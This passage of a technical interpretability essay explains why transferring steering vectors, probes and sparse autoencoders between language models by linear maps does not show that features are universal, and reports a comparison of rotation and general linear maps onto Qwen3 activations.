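Moving a steering vector, a probe or a whole SAE between models requires only a linear map that preserves the relevant directions. Because the map may stretch the space, these transfers can succeed even if RSA is low, so their success doesn't confirm analogous feature universality. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* presents similar geometry as the condition for moving steering vectors, but the least-squares map it uses could also correct for stretching. A shared dictionary doesn't even require a single linear map between the models, because each model has its own encoder and decoder.

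Claims about angles and distances carry over between models only if the models have similar geometry. If January's nearest neighbour in one model is March, a linear map to another model doesn't guarantee that the same is true there. Clustering decoder vectors may also group features differently in the two models. Removing a concept by deleting everything along its direction may have different effects too, since a linear map can stretch the space and tilt other concepts towards that direction. Aligning two models without shared text, by matching the distances within each, would also depend on similar geometry.

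Ognev and colleagues attached a new model to their dictionary through a map into Qwen3's activations. A map restricted to rotation did worse on every measure than a general linear map. This suggests that a general linear map describes the relationship between models from different families better than a rotation does, though the comparison isn't perfectly even because the rotation used rescaled activations. Even the general linear map kept only about 70% of the explained variance of the new model's own SAE, compared with 97% to 98% for a newly trained encoder and decoder.
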